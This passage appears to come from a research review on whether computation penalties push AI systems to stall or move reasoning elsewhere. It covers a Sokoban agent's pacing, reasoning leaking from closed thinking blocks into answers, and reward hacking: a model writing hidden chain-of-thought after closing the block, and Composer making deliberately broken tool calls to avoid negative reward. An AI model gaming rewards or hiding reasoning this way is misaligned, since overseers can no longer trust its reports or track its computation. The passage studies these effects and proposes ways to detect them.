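
This is also the only one of the four tests in which a penalty caused the change. The researchers compared agents trained with different penalties and measured both ways of stalling. The agents shifted to the less penalized way, as the price model in the previous section predicts. The computation stayed the same, because the network performs three updates per step whether the agent moves or waits.

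Two details fit less well. The first is performance, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as "similar" across these agents, although the share of medium levels solved fell from 70 to 60 percent. That drop is twice the gain from six thinking steps. Shorter training does not explain it, because the original agent already solved 67 percent of these levels after 500 million steps. With only three networks per penalty, part of the drop may be chance, but the experiment does not show that a lightly penalized way to wait leaves performance unchanged.

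The amount of stalling is also puzzling, because the price model predicts more waiting when the penalty for it falls, yet the total did not rise. Perhaps a few steps are enough to settle most plans, so further waiting has little value however small the penalty. Another possible reason is that the penalty is only part of what the agent loses by waiting, as the next calculation shows.

### When pacing pays

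The earlier estimate for a four-move circle counted only the finishing bonus. A fuller one also includes the last box and the steps that the agent saves by finishing. Six extra steps cost 0.6 points. Suppose the agent would finish a level in 30 steps if all went well, and would otherwise get stuck with three boxes in place and circle until step 120. Finishing is then worth about 20 points more than failing:

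10 (finishing bonus) + 1 (last box) + 9 (90 fewer steps) = 20

Pacing for six steps therefore breaks even if it raises the chance of finishing by

0.6 / 20 = 3 percentage points

Six thinking steps raised it by 4.7 points on average, so on this simple calculation pacing pays.

The figure of 20 points agrees well with the test results. Between 100 million and two billion training steps, the agent's success rate on medium levels rose from 47.9 to 76.6 percent, and its average score rose from −0.98 to 4.52. That comes to about 19 points for each additional level solved. The break-even point depends slightly on the time limit, which the researchers varied at random between 91 and 120 steps in training. At 91 steps, the agent loses fewer points when it fails, which raises the break-even point to 3.5 percentage points.

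But the calculation counts all rewards in full, and the training objective did not. Taufeeque and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97, as Guez and colleagues had done. Each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by 3 percent, so a reward 35 steps away counts for only about a third of its value. With discounting, finishing at step 30 is worth about 5.8 points more than failing, as seen from the start of the level. Finishing at step 36, after six steps of pacing, is worth about 4.8 points more. Let p be the chance of finishing without pacing and q the chance with it. Pacing then pays if

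4.8 × q > 5.8 × p

This means that q has to be at least 1.2 times p. (The calculation leaves out the rewards for the first three boxes. Pacing delays those too, so the true requirement is somewhat stricter.)

| Chance of finishing without pacing | Chance needed for six steps of pacing to pay |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 77% | 92% |

On this stricter calculation, the average benefit is too small. An increase from 77 to 81 percent is only a factor of 1.06, so an agent that paced for six steps on every medium level would lose more than it gained. The possible benefit is even smaller on the training levels. By the end of training, the agent solved 99.3 percent of unfiltered test levels, so more time could raise its success there by at most 0.7 percentage points on average.

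Pacing can still be worthwhile if the agent does it selectively, on levels where the extra time makes a large difference. The agent seems to do this, since its plan is poor at the start of cycles. The 4.7-point figure probably also understates the value of pacing, because the agent in that experiment could already pace when it needed to. The thinking steps partly replaced cycles it would have made anyway, which saved moves instead of solving more levels. With six thinking steps, the agent scored better on 19 percent of the levels, all of which it had already been solving, and worse on 5 percent.

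A direct test would prevent the agent from circling, give it no thinking steps instead, and compare its discounted score with that of an agent that can circle freely. If training favours circling because it gives the agent time to think, preventing it should lower the score.

With discounting, the size of the step penalty has little effect on whether pacing is worthwhile. Guez and colleagues give their step penalty as 0.01, a tenth of the one that Taufeeque and colleagues used. Without discounting, this would lower the break-even point for six steps from 3 percentage points to about 0.5. With discounting, q still has to be about 1.2 times p. A larger step penalty lowers the return from pacing, but it also lowers the return from failing, because an agent that fails is penalized until time runs out, and the two effects almost cancel. In a set-up like this one, the discount factor does more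 than the step penalty to discourage stalling.

Discounting may help explain why a smaller NOOP penalty did not lead to more stalling. On a level the agent will solve anyway, discounting adds very roughly 0.1 points to the loss from each wasted step. Halving the NOOP penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 would then reduce the total loss from waiting by only about a quarter.

### What the extra updates do

If pacing gives the network time to plan, the plan should develop from one update to the next. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this in a DRC(3,3) agent they trained. They made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra updates, and used probes to read its plan after each one. On average, the plan predicted the agent's later moves more accurately as the updates went on.

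In individual levels, the plan's routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the plan first contains an obvious route for a box and then, a few updates later, a longer one that avoids an obstacle.

Bush and colleagues also showed that the agent acts on these plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, then edited the network's state to mark the short route as one the agent would not use. Edits to the agent's own planned path made it take the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Edits to the planned path of a box succeeded in 56 to 81 percent of cases. Random edits of a similar size succeeded in at most 34 percent.

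Finally, they compared copies of the agent from different points in its early training. The copies whose plans the probes could read most accurately also gained the most from five thinking steps. This is only a correlation, and both measures could rise simply because the agent was getting better at the game. But it is what we would expect if the network uses the extra time to improve the plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. They found that the network stores its plan directly in particular grids of its state, which they call path channels ("channel" is the usual term for such a grid in image-processing networks). In a grid for "right", for example, a high number on a square means a box there will move right.

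The network builds a plan in several stages:

1. When it sees the board, it marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
2. At each update, it extends the routes by a few squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It prefers to go straight and turns mainly when it cannot continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
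4. Where two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

One of their examples shows why three updates may not be enough. A box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network's state contains both routes during the first step, and the network settles on one only during the second. If this simple choice takes more than one step, a level with four boxes and several obstacles could easily take longer.

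Extra steps help only because the plan survives from one step to the next. The researchers tested this by erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current view of the board. The share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they erased the other channels in the same way. There are fewer of these other channels, but erasing an equally small random selection of path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 percent.

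### Whether the agent weighs the price of time

There is only weak evidence that the network compares the benefit of a few more steps with the penalty for taking them, although Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing "purposeful". They trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle, and it reached an F1 score of only 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for always guessing yes. The network apparently has no clear internal signal that it is pacing.

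The path channels do not seem to contain the step penalty either. If they did, the numbers along a long route should be lower than those along a short one, and they are not. The network still tends to choose short routes because it extends every route by only a few squares per update, so a short route usually connects a box to its target first. By interfering with this process, the researchers could make the agent take the longer of two routes.

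The most cautious interpretation is that the weighing happened during training. Networks that circled when their plans were unfinished scored better than networks that pushed a box too soon, and training reinforced the circling. This means an agent can respond to a runtime penalty without representing it internally, so looking for that representation inside the network is not a reliable way to judge the penalty.

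Researchers also disagree about whether the planning amounts to search. In their first paper on the agent, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't do this. They could not find separate values for competing plans, and the number of thinking steps a level required was only weakly related to how much effort A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it.

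Bush and colleagues, by contrast, describe the process as closely resembling a search from both ends at once. The later work on path channels found competing routes and a mechanism that selects among them, and its authors now call the agent a mesa-optimizer, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. But that mechanism picks the route with the highest numbers, and those numbers depend partly on which route connected first and partly on built-in preferences for certain directions. Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation a search must involve. The answer matters for the safety argument about speed priors, which concerns search in particular, but it matters less for deciding whether the agent stalls to think, since extra updates extend and correct the plan either way.

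This evidence all comes from small networks playing one game, and the game makes stalling unusually easy to recognize. The board stays the same while the agent walks around, so pacing brings it back to exactly the same state. In a richer environment, an agent could gain time through a harmless detour that never returns to its starting point, and a count of cycles would miss it. Giving the agent free thinking steps could still reveal this kind of stalling, because an agent that takes detours to gain time should take fewer when it has already had the time it needs.

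## Checking whether reasoning has moved from the thinking block into the answer

Language models are a second test case. If developers penalize or close the thinking block, the reasoning is most likely to move to the answer.

### How a template closes the thinking block

A hybrid reasoning model uses the same weights in two modes. In THINK mode, it reasons in a thinking block before answering. In NO-THINK mode, it is supposed to answer directly, which saves time and money.

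In Qwen3, a family of open hybrid models, the mode depends on the chat template, the fixed text that software places around a user's message. In THINK mode, the template ends where the model's turn begins. The model then writes a marker that opens the thinking block, its reasoning, a marker that closes the block, and the answer. In NO-THINK mode, the template adds both markers with only a blank line between them, so the model starts writing after the closed block.

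The closed thinking block prevents the model from writing any tokens there, but the template doesn't limit the length of the answer. The model can still reason through a problem in the answer, including raising doubts and correcting itself. Thinking leakage is THINK-mode reasoning that reappears in NO-THINK responses.

### When NO-THINK answers earn more

Some developers train a model to choose its own mode. To discourage unnecessary thinking, they reward a correct answer more if the model left the thinking block empty. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, studied what happens under such a reward:

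| Mode | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| THINK | 1 | 0 |
| NO-THINK | 2 | −1 |

This penalty applies to any use of the thinking block, however many tokens it contains. The label depends only on the first token of the response, so if the model closes the block immediately, training treats the response as NO-THINK, whatever comes afterwards.

Suppose a model solves 80 percent of some type of problem when it reasons and 50 percent when it answers directly. Its expected reward is 0.8 in THINK mode and 0.5 for a direct answer (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1). If it closes the thinking block and reasons in the answer instead, and this works equally well, its expected reward is 1.4 (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1), the highest of the three. With these rewards, moving the reasoning beats THINK mode whenever reasoning solves the problem more than half the time. Below that rate, the penalty for wrong NO-THINK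 answers makes THINK mode the better choice.

Gan and colleagues call the result reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In one of their examples, a model closes the thinking block immediately, then writes a long chain of thought with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively". It writes the closing marker a second time before giving the correct answer.

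They also measured how this behaviour develops. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with the rewards in the table and looked for such words in its NO-THINK responses on three mathematics benchmarks. The words appeared in 3.9 percent of these responses after 100 training steps, 17.9 percent after 300 and 94.2 percent after 500. If the model had been thinking less, the total length of its responses to a set of competition problems should have kept falling, but it did not.

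The same problem occurred in the AutoThink models from *Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Their three-stage training did not limit the length of NO-THINK responses. Gan and colleagues tested the models on AIME24, the 2024 edition of a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students. After the first stage of training, NO-THINK responses averaged 10,845 tokens and THINK responses 11,976. Counting only the thinking block would suggest that the model had stopped thinking in 23 percent of its responses, but those responses were only 9 percent shorter than the others.

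The lengths were this close only on AIME24. Across five benchmarks, the first-stage model's responses averaged 5,876 tokens in NO-THINK mode and 9,712 in THINK mode. After the third stage, the NO-THINK average was 2,570.

### Limiting the answer

One remedy is to limit the length of NO-THINK responses, and *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets the same limit for every problem. Gan and colleagues argue that no single limit can work well. A model may reason at length about 1 + 1 and still write fewer tokens than a plain solution to a competition problem requires. A limit high enough to allow plain solutions to hard problems therefore also allows hidden reasoning on easy ones.

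Their own method, TNT, sets a separate limit for each problem. During training, the model answers every problem several times, and some of these responses use the thinking block. The text after the block is usually a clean solution with no further deliberation, so its length indicates how long a direct answer should be. The limit is

limit = 2 × average length of the solutions after the thinking block

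If none of the responses to a problem used the thinking block, the limit is 1,000 tokens. A NO-THINK response over the limit receives −2, even if it is correct.

In one example, the original model thinks for 1,342 tokens about a continued fraction and then writes a 479-token solution, which would set the limit at 958 tokens. The model trained with TNT answers in NO-THINK mode with 579 tokens, well within that limit.

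With the limit, words that suggest thinking appeared in 5.1 percent of NO-THINK responses after 500 steps, compared with 94.2 percent without it. The next table gives averages over the five benchmarks for several versions of the same 1.5B model, all measured by Gan and colleagues.

| Model | Tokens in NO-THINK responses | Tokens in all responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 12,736 | 37.0% |
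| AutoThink, stage 1 | 5,876 | 8,140 | 34.5% |
| AutoThink, stage 3 | 2,570 | 6,352 | 40.0% |
| AdaptThink, default setting | 2,281 | 5,104 | 36.1% |
| TNT | 837 | 5,893 | 41.0% |

The column for all responses better shows whether computation fell. TNT cut total length by 54 percent while accuracy rose by four points, so it removed some computation that the model did not need. AdaptThink cut total length further, despite more leakage, but its accuracy was slightly below the original model's.

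The NO-THINK column is harder to interpret because the models use that mode for different problems. On AIME24, TNT used NO-THINK for 1.7 percent of its responses, while AdaptThink used it for 44 percent. TNT's NO-THINK responses may be short on average partly because it uses the mode mainly for easy problems.

The experiment with and without the limit shows that a reward gap can lead to hidden reasoning and that a limit can suppress most of it. But Gan and colleagues did not train a version with equal rewards for the two modes, so the experiment does not establish how much of the hidden reasoning came from the gap. Two other studies suggest that some of it might have appeared without the gap.

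### Training with the block closed

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models entirely in NO-THINK mode. The template closed the thinking block in every response, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

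On 90 competition problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B in NO-THINK mode rose from 0.17 to 0.43, and its responses came to resemble its THINK-mode responses in several ways. The smaller models changed in the same direction.

| Measure, before and after training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2.5k → 4.7k | 3.0k → 6.3k | 2.7k → 7.2k |
| Reflection words per response | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
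| Think win rate | 50% → 84% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 94% |
| Activation shift | 0 → 0.21 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.56 |

Reflection words are words and phrases like "wait", "hmm" and "let me check". The other two measures use the original model as a reference.

**The think win rate.** For each response y, the researchers calculate how much more likely its tokens are under the THINK prompt than under the NO-THINK prompt:

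score(y) = (1/|y|) × Σ [log p(yₜ | THINK prompt) − log p(yₜ | NO-THINK prompt)]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and p is the probability that the original model gives to token yₜ after the prompt and all earlier tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.30 under the THINK prompt and 0.20 under the NO-THINK prompt, it contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. The think win rate compares responses from the trained model (y) with NO-THINK responses from the original model (y′):

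think win rate = P[score(y) > score(y′)] + ½ P[score(y) = score(y′)]

The original model's NO-THINK responses have a win rate of 50 percent by definition, and text from its thinking block reaches 100 percent.

The win rate measures how consistently responses have shifted towards THINK mode, but not how far. If every response shifted slightly, the win rate could still be close to 100 percent. Qwen3-1.7B has a win rate of 84 percent even though its responses contain only about three reflection words, compared with well over a hundred in THINK mode.

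**The activation shift.** Activations are the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. The researchers averaged them at a middle layer while a model read a fixed set of the original model's NO-THINK responses. They calculated two differences:

v = original model with THINK prompt − original model with NO-THINK prompt

δ = trained model with NO-THINK prompt − original model with NO-THINK prompt

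The vector v points from NO-THINK to THINK mode, and δ is the change that training produced. The activation shift is the part of δ that lies along v, as a fraction of the length of v:

α = (δ · v) / |v|²

An α of 0 means no movement towards THINK mode, and 1 means movement equal to the whole difference between the modes. In a two-dimensional example with v = (2, 0) and δ = (1.12, 1.16), α = 2.24 / 4 = 0.56, which is the value for Qwen3-8B. The other component of δ, 1.16, is 0.58 times the length of v, which also matches the measurement for that model. Training therefore changed the model's activations about as much in other directions as towards THINK mode, and α does not measure those other changes.

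Because the text is the same in every case, the shift cannot simply be a side effect of the trained model writing longer responses.

### Removing the THINK component

A model that learned better ways to solve problems might also write longer, more careful answers, so finding that its answers resemble THINK mode does not prove that leakage caused the gain in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested whether it did by swapping part of the activations between the original and trained versions of Qwen3-8B.

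For each layer, the researchers used the original model to find eight directions that capture much of the difference between the modes. While the trained model generated a response, they ran the original model on the same tokens. At nearly every layer, they replaced the trained model's activations along these directions with the original model's and left everything else unchanged. They also did the reverse, replacing the original model's activations along these directions with the trained model's.

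| Model, in NO-THINK mode | Correct responses out of 180 | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 2.7k |
| Trained | 74 | 7.0k |
| Trained, with the original's THINK component | 44 | 4.2k |
| Original, with the trained model's THINK component | 54 | 4.5k |

Training produced 40 additional correct responses, and the exchange removed 30 of them, or 75 percent. The reverse exchange gave the original model half of the gain. As controls, exchanging the eight directions along which the activations vary most overall removed 22 percent of the gain, and exchanging eight random directions removed none. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 180 responses, but the difference between the THINK component and the controls is large.

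Two further experiments indicate how the leakage arises. The four tokens of the empty block are the only sign that the model is in NO-THINK mode, and this information can reach later tokens only through attention heads, which carry information between positions in a transformer. The researchers stopped the 5 percent of heads that attend most to the block from reading it. This moved the original model most of the way to THINK mode (α = 0.78), while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect. The change from training passes through some of the same heads. Copying the output of one of them from the trained model into the original reproduced 44 percent of the activation shift, measured at a later layer.

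They also exaggerated the effect of training by multiplying the change in the model's weights. With the change tripled, Qwen3-8B wrote the marker that closes a thinking block in 51 percent of its NO-THINK responses, although no block was open. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 such responses. Across all the multipliers they tried, the marker typically appeared about 91 percent of the way through the response, almost exactly where it appears in THINK mode. Accuracy reached 0.72 but never exceeded the original model's THINK accuracy of 0.74. These models are far from anything that training produced, but the stray marker is hard to explain unless training was bringing back THINK mode.

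### How much of the gain depends on leakage

In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B in NO-THINK mode. They trained each model with three methods: GRPO, imitation of written reasoning, and a form of self-distillation in which a frozen copy of the model serves as the teacher. They then tested saved checkpoints on 120 competition problems, with 16 responses to each problem.

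In the researchers' causal model, training can raise accuracy in two ways. It can change the weights so that the model solves problems better within NO-THINK mode, or it can move the model's activations towards THINK mode. To separate the two, they compare the four combinations of original or trained weights with activations at their original or trained position along the line between the modes.

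They observe two of these situations directly and produce the other two by intervening at one layer as the model writes. Steering adds a vector that points towards THINK mode to the original model's activations. Counter-steering subtracts from the trained model's activations the average movement along that vector that training produced. For Qwen3-8B after 500 steps of GRPO, the accuracies are:

| | Original position | Trained position |
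|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.178 (observed) | 0.273 (steering) |
| Trained weights | 0.349 (counter-steering) | 0.472 (observed) |

The leakage ratio is the share of the gain that counter-steering removes:

(0.472 − 0.349) / (0.472 − 0.178) = 0.42

The result depends somewhat on the starting point. Steering the original model by the same amount raises accuracy by 0.095, or 32 percent of the gain.

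Nine of the fifteen checkpoints that Liu and Honavar examined had both improved and moved towards THINK mode. Their leakage ratios ranged from 42 to 79 percent, with GRPO at around 50 percent and imitation at around 60 percent. Among the Qwen checkpoints with similar accuracy, imitation had moved the model about twice as far towards THINK mode as GRPO had, so leakage cannot be judged from accuracy alone.

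Counter-steering doesn't seem to lower accuracy just by disrupting the model. Subtracting movement along a random direction, or towards the clean solutions that follow the thinking block, barely changed accuracy. Two checkpoints had moved away from THINK mode during training and become less accurate. Counter-steering them means adding the THINK vector, and this raised their accuracy by about 0.017, whereas general disruption would have lowered it.

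Counter-steering still disrupts the models somewhat, as they get stuck in repetition more often. But overall, 91 percent of the loss in accuracy persisted among responses that ended normally. The 79 percent ratio is more doubtful, because repetition at that checkpoint rose from 5 to 28 percent of responses. Without that checkpoint, the highest ratio is 63 percent.

The ratios may also be too low. After counter-steering, the Qwen3-8B checkpoint in the table still wrote 6,991 tokens per response, against 4,268 for the original model, and used reasoning words about twice as often as the original. Some of the remaining gain could therefore come from leakage that a single direction does not capture. Liu and Honavar note this limit and do not treat the remainder as new ability.

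The estimate also depends on the choice of intervention. Zhu and colleagues removed 75 percent of the gain when they exchanged eight directions, but only 22 percent when they exchanged one. The two studies used different training runs, problems and ways of finding the direction, so their percentages do not measure the same quantity. Both support the conclusion that leakage accounts for a substantial share of the gain, but neither gives an exact figure.

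### Leakage without a price

Neither study penalized thinking-block tokens. The template closed the block before, during and after training, so its token count was always zero and could not fall. The experiments show that a model can do work in the answer that it would usually do in the block, and that ordinary training can increase this, but they do not show that a runtime penalty moved the work there.

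Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation that needs no penalty. Reasoning in the answer helps the model get problems right, so a reward for correct answers is enough to encourage it. They sampled 20 NO-THINK responses from the original Qwen3-8B to each of 256 training problems. Among responses to the same problem, the correct ones resembled THINK mode slightly more than the wrong ones. GRPO strengthens correct responses and whatever they have in common. A single training step on these responses increased the activation shift by 0.0075. When they shuffled the rewards among responses to the same problem, the shift fell by 0.0022 instead, so the movement towards THINK mode depended on which responses were correct.

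The trained models also do not simply reproduce THINK mode in the answer. In THINK mode, the original models in that study wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per response, with 120 to 130 reflection words. The trained Qwen3-8B wrote 7,200 tokens with 13 reflection words, about a quarter as many per token.

Some of the gain seems to come from using reasoning more efficiently. Zhu and colleagues steered the original Qwen3-8B until it used reflection words about as often as the trained model, but its accuracy was 0.29, compared with 0.43 after training. Liu and Honavar found a similar difference. Their best steered version of Qwen3-8B needed 14,587 tokens per response to reach an accuracy of 0.451, while the GRPO checkpoint reached 0.472 with 9,293. GRPO training limited responses to 8,192 tokens, which rewarded the model for reaching an answer sooner.

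That checkpoint kept 85 percent of THINK mode's accuracy while using 52 percent of the tokens. For a developer who wants to reduce computation, this is a real saving, even though much of the improvement in NO-THINK accuracy depends on leakage. The result would be misleading only if the model were described as answering without thinking.

### Giving each mode its own weights

Leakage might also happen because the same weights produce both kinds of response. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested separating some of these weights. In every layer of a transformer, attention is followed by an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. The researchers gave each layer two MLPs, one per mode, and the user's choice of mode determines which one runs for the whole response. The modes still share the attention heads and all other weights.

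The researchers trained this model on equal numbers of THINK and NO-THINK examples and compared it with an ordinary model with the same starting weights. On AIME24, the version based on Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 4,101 tokens and 0.35 reflection words per NO-THINK response, compared with 8,665 tokens and 6.01 reflection words for the ordinary model. It was also more accurate in NO-THINK mode, at 45 percent compared with 35. In THINK mode, both models were about 60 percent accurate.

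Shared weights therefore seem to contribute to leakage when a model learns from examples. But these examples were ideal for separation, because the researchers removed every NO-THINK answer that was too long or contained reflection words. Training that rewards only correctness would push the NO-THINK MLPs toward supporting reasoning in the answer, and separate weights would not prevent that.

### A procedure for finding moved reasoning

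Token counts should cover the whole response, including any code comments, and the report should give the average for each mode and the share of responses in each. If the thinking block shrinks while the total stays the same, reasoning has probably moved into the answer. The modes should be compared on the same problems, since a model that chooses its own mode may use NO-THINK only for easy ones.

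A long answer doesn't necessarily contain reasoning moved from the thinking block. Wang and colleagues found that the released Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens on AIME24 in NO-THINK mode, compared with 16,466 in THINK mode. But its NO-THINK responses contained almost no reflection words, and accuracy was 23 percent, compared with 68 percent in THINK mode. Repetition may explain part of the length. Liu and Honavar found that about 8 percent of the same model's NO-THINK responses got stuck in a loop. A few very long responses can raise an average considerably, so it helps to report the median and count looping responses separately.

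**Counting reasoning markers**, such as "wait" and "alternatively", helps distinguish deliberation from a long explanation and doesn't require access to the model's weights. The list of markers has to suit the model. Liu and Honavar found that MiniCPM4.1-8B tends to use words like "suppose", "notice" and "hence" in its reasoning. It uses the words typical of Qwen only about a quarter as often as Qwen3-8B does, so a list made for Qwen would miss most of its reasoning.

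A model can also reason without relying on reflection words. Qwen3-4B-Instruct has no thinking block, and in tests by Wang and colleagues it solved 63 percent of AIME24 problems with 9,932 tokens and only about two reflection words per response. Penalizing these words directly, or removing them from the training data, will probably make them less informative, because a model can stop using them while still working through the reasoning steps.

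Two measures compare the answers with the model's own THINK text. The think win rate can detect changes in style that a word list misses, and the activation shift shows whether the model's internal state has changed even when the text is the same. Both require access to the original model, and both measure similarity to how it used to reason. If training produced a new style of reasoning, such as terse notes, the win rate could fall even though reasoning continued in the answer.

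A similar style is also weak evidence that the reasoning is useful. Liu and Honavar steered Qwen3-8B at six layers. Steering at the deepest of these made reasoning words almost twice as common but raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Interventions such as exchanging activations or counter-steering can show whether accuracy depends on the THINK component. The experiment needs control directions of similar size, a count of responses that loop or reach the length limit, and ideally interventions in both directions. Even then, the result applies only to the component the experimenter chose.

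An experimenter without access to activations could stop each NO-THINK response at the length of a normal solution and immediately ask for the final answer. If accuracy falls sharply, the model probably needed the additional text. The interruption may also lower accuracy, so the experimenter should run the same test on the original model.

Showing that a penalty moved the reasoning requires comparing penalties of different sizes. Here that means training otherwise identical models with different gaps between the rewards for the two modes, including a gap of zero. If the penalty moves reasoning, models trained with a larger gap should use fewer thinking-block tokens and do more reasoning in the answer. Comparing a model only with itself before training would exaggerate the penalty's effect, because a reward for correct answers can lengthen NO-THINK responses on its own.

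## Checking tool calls, code comments and stored notes

A language model with tools can reason outside its thinking block and final answer. When a coding agent edits a file, it writes the new code inside a tool call, and that code can contain comments of any length. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model can currently read. Later forward passes can use both the call and its result, so a tool call can carry reasoning just as the thinking block can. A call can also run a program that does the calculation, or save a result the agent will need later.

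### Reasoning in comments and commands

Composer 2 is a coding model from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI agents. The model can read and edit files, search a codebase and the web, and run commands in a terminal. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), during reinforcement learning the model would begin to write long chains of thought in code comments, or stop using every tool except the terminal. Cursor monitors training for habits like these and occasionally adds rewards to correct them.

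Cursor gives no rates for either habit and does not attribute the comments to its length penalty. That penalty counts both thinking tokens and tool-calling tokens, so it presumably covered the comments too, but Cursor has not published the weights. If tool-calling tokens had a lower weight, the model would be penalized less for reasoning in comments than in its thinking. However, the experiments on thinking leakage showed that a reward for correct answers can draw reasoning into an open channel even without a penalty, which may have happened here. Cursor could test these explanations by comparing models trained with different weights.

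The shift to the terminal is even harder to interpret. A terminal can read, edit and search files, so a model could drop its other tools without reasoning any differently. Cursor does attribute another change in tool use to the length penalty, saying that the model learned to make several calls at once. That reduces the number of turns, but not necessarily the number of calls.

In another case, Cursor did trace a habit to the reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. The researchers fixed the problem by counting those examples as failures. Because they found a specific gap in the scoring and closed it, the evidence of a cause is much stronger here than in the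 observation about comments.

Reasoning can also appear in commands that do nothing. Ronacher (2026), a software developer, reports in *What Is Reasoning* that he and others have seen older models, with thinking disabled, reason in terminal commands that send their thoughts to /dev/null, which discards all input. The text of the command still stays in the model's context. Ronacher gives no rates and does not name the models. He adds that a custom "think" tool can also draw out reasoning, but only when the model's built-in thinking is off, which resembles an informal substitution test. Thinking was off in both cases, so a penalty on thinking tokens did not cause the behaviour.

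*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can reason in code comments when a prompt asks them to. The researchers told four models to reason only in comments, only in executable code, in both, in an ordinary chain of thought, or not at all. Comments did at least as well as ordinary chain of thought in most combinations of model and benchmark. On grade-school mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash solved every problem with comments and 89 percent with chain of thought. On the hardest benchmark, three of the four models solved only 3 to 10 percent of problems when they had to answer immediately. These results are not very surprising, because comments without code are a chain of thought written with comment markers.

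When Su and colleagues limited Gemini to 30 percent of its usual tokens, its accuracy fell to zero with comments but only to 43 percent with executable code. They suggest that unfinished code still conveys its purpose better than an unfinished sentence. Another possible reason is that they took the answers in the code condition from the program's output, and even a short program can do a lot of computation.

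### Programs that do the work

When a model reasons in code, the form of its reasoning changes, and usually an interpreter also carries out the individual steps. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects on 40 algorithmic tasks. The model either reasoned in ordinary language, wrote a program and traced through it itself, or wrote a program that an interpreter ran. Almost all of the benefit came from the interpreter, since the model was only 0.15 percentage points more accurate when it traced the program than when it used ordinary language, but 31.6 points more accurate when the interpreter ran the program.

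In the serial-task test described earlier, a ten-line script can follow a million moves of the A5 task, and it takes no more tokens than a script for a hundred moves. By running such a script, a model could therefore stay accurate on sequences far too long for one forward pass, with an almost empty thinking block and a short answer.

Moving work into a program can still greatly reduce total computation. Composer 2 has 32 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token), so it performs roughly 64 billion arithmetic operations per token. A simple Python loop of a million steps takes perhaps a few hundred million machine instructions, far fewer than the model's operations for one token. People can also read the script and rerun it with the intermediate values printed, which they can't do with a forward pass. The reduction disappears if the program runs an exhaustive search for hours,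 or if it calls another language model whose tokens nobody counts.

Developers sometimes ask for this shift directly. One of the agent prompts in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) tells the model to keep its reasoning succinct and "let the code do the heavy lifting", and allows up to 20 code executions. Adding such an instruction could shorten the thinking block even without a penalty, so comparisons of models before and after a penalty need to use the same prompt.

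The amount of code doesn't show how much of the work the interpreter did, because a model can write a long program and still work out the answer in prose. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) therefore uses two measures for THINC, a model trained to reason mainly in code. THINC writes an average of 349 lines of code per problem, compared with 40 to 261 for three other models. The researchers also checked whether the final answers came from the interpreter's output. On one competition problem, THINC only rewrote a + b + ab as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1 in its opening text, then used a series of programs to compute and check the answer.

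### How storage extends a calculation

External memory is information that a system stores outside its own activations and reads back later. Storing a result doesn't compute anything, but it lets a later step continue where an earlier one stopped. He and colleagues trained four-layer networks that could follow about 30 A5 rearrangements in one pass. If such a network could save the current arrangement, one of only 60 possibilities, and read it at the start of the next call, ten calls could cover about 300 rearrangements. The calls would contain no written reasoning, and the stored note would never be longer than one symbol.

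Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, show that an agent may need as little as one bit of memory. In their load-unload problem, the agent travels back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point, and it cannot tell from its current observation which way to go. It sets the bit when it unloads, then keeps going right until it reaches the loading point.

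They also describe a design in which the agent can change its memory and move in the same step, so the best policy takes no extra steps. If writing to memory were a separate action, each change would take its own step, and a step penalty would count it. A developer who sets a step penalty therefore needs to know which kind of memory the agent has.

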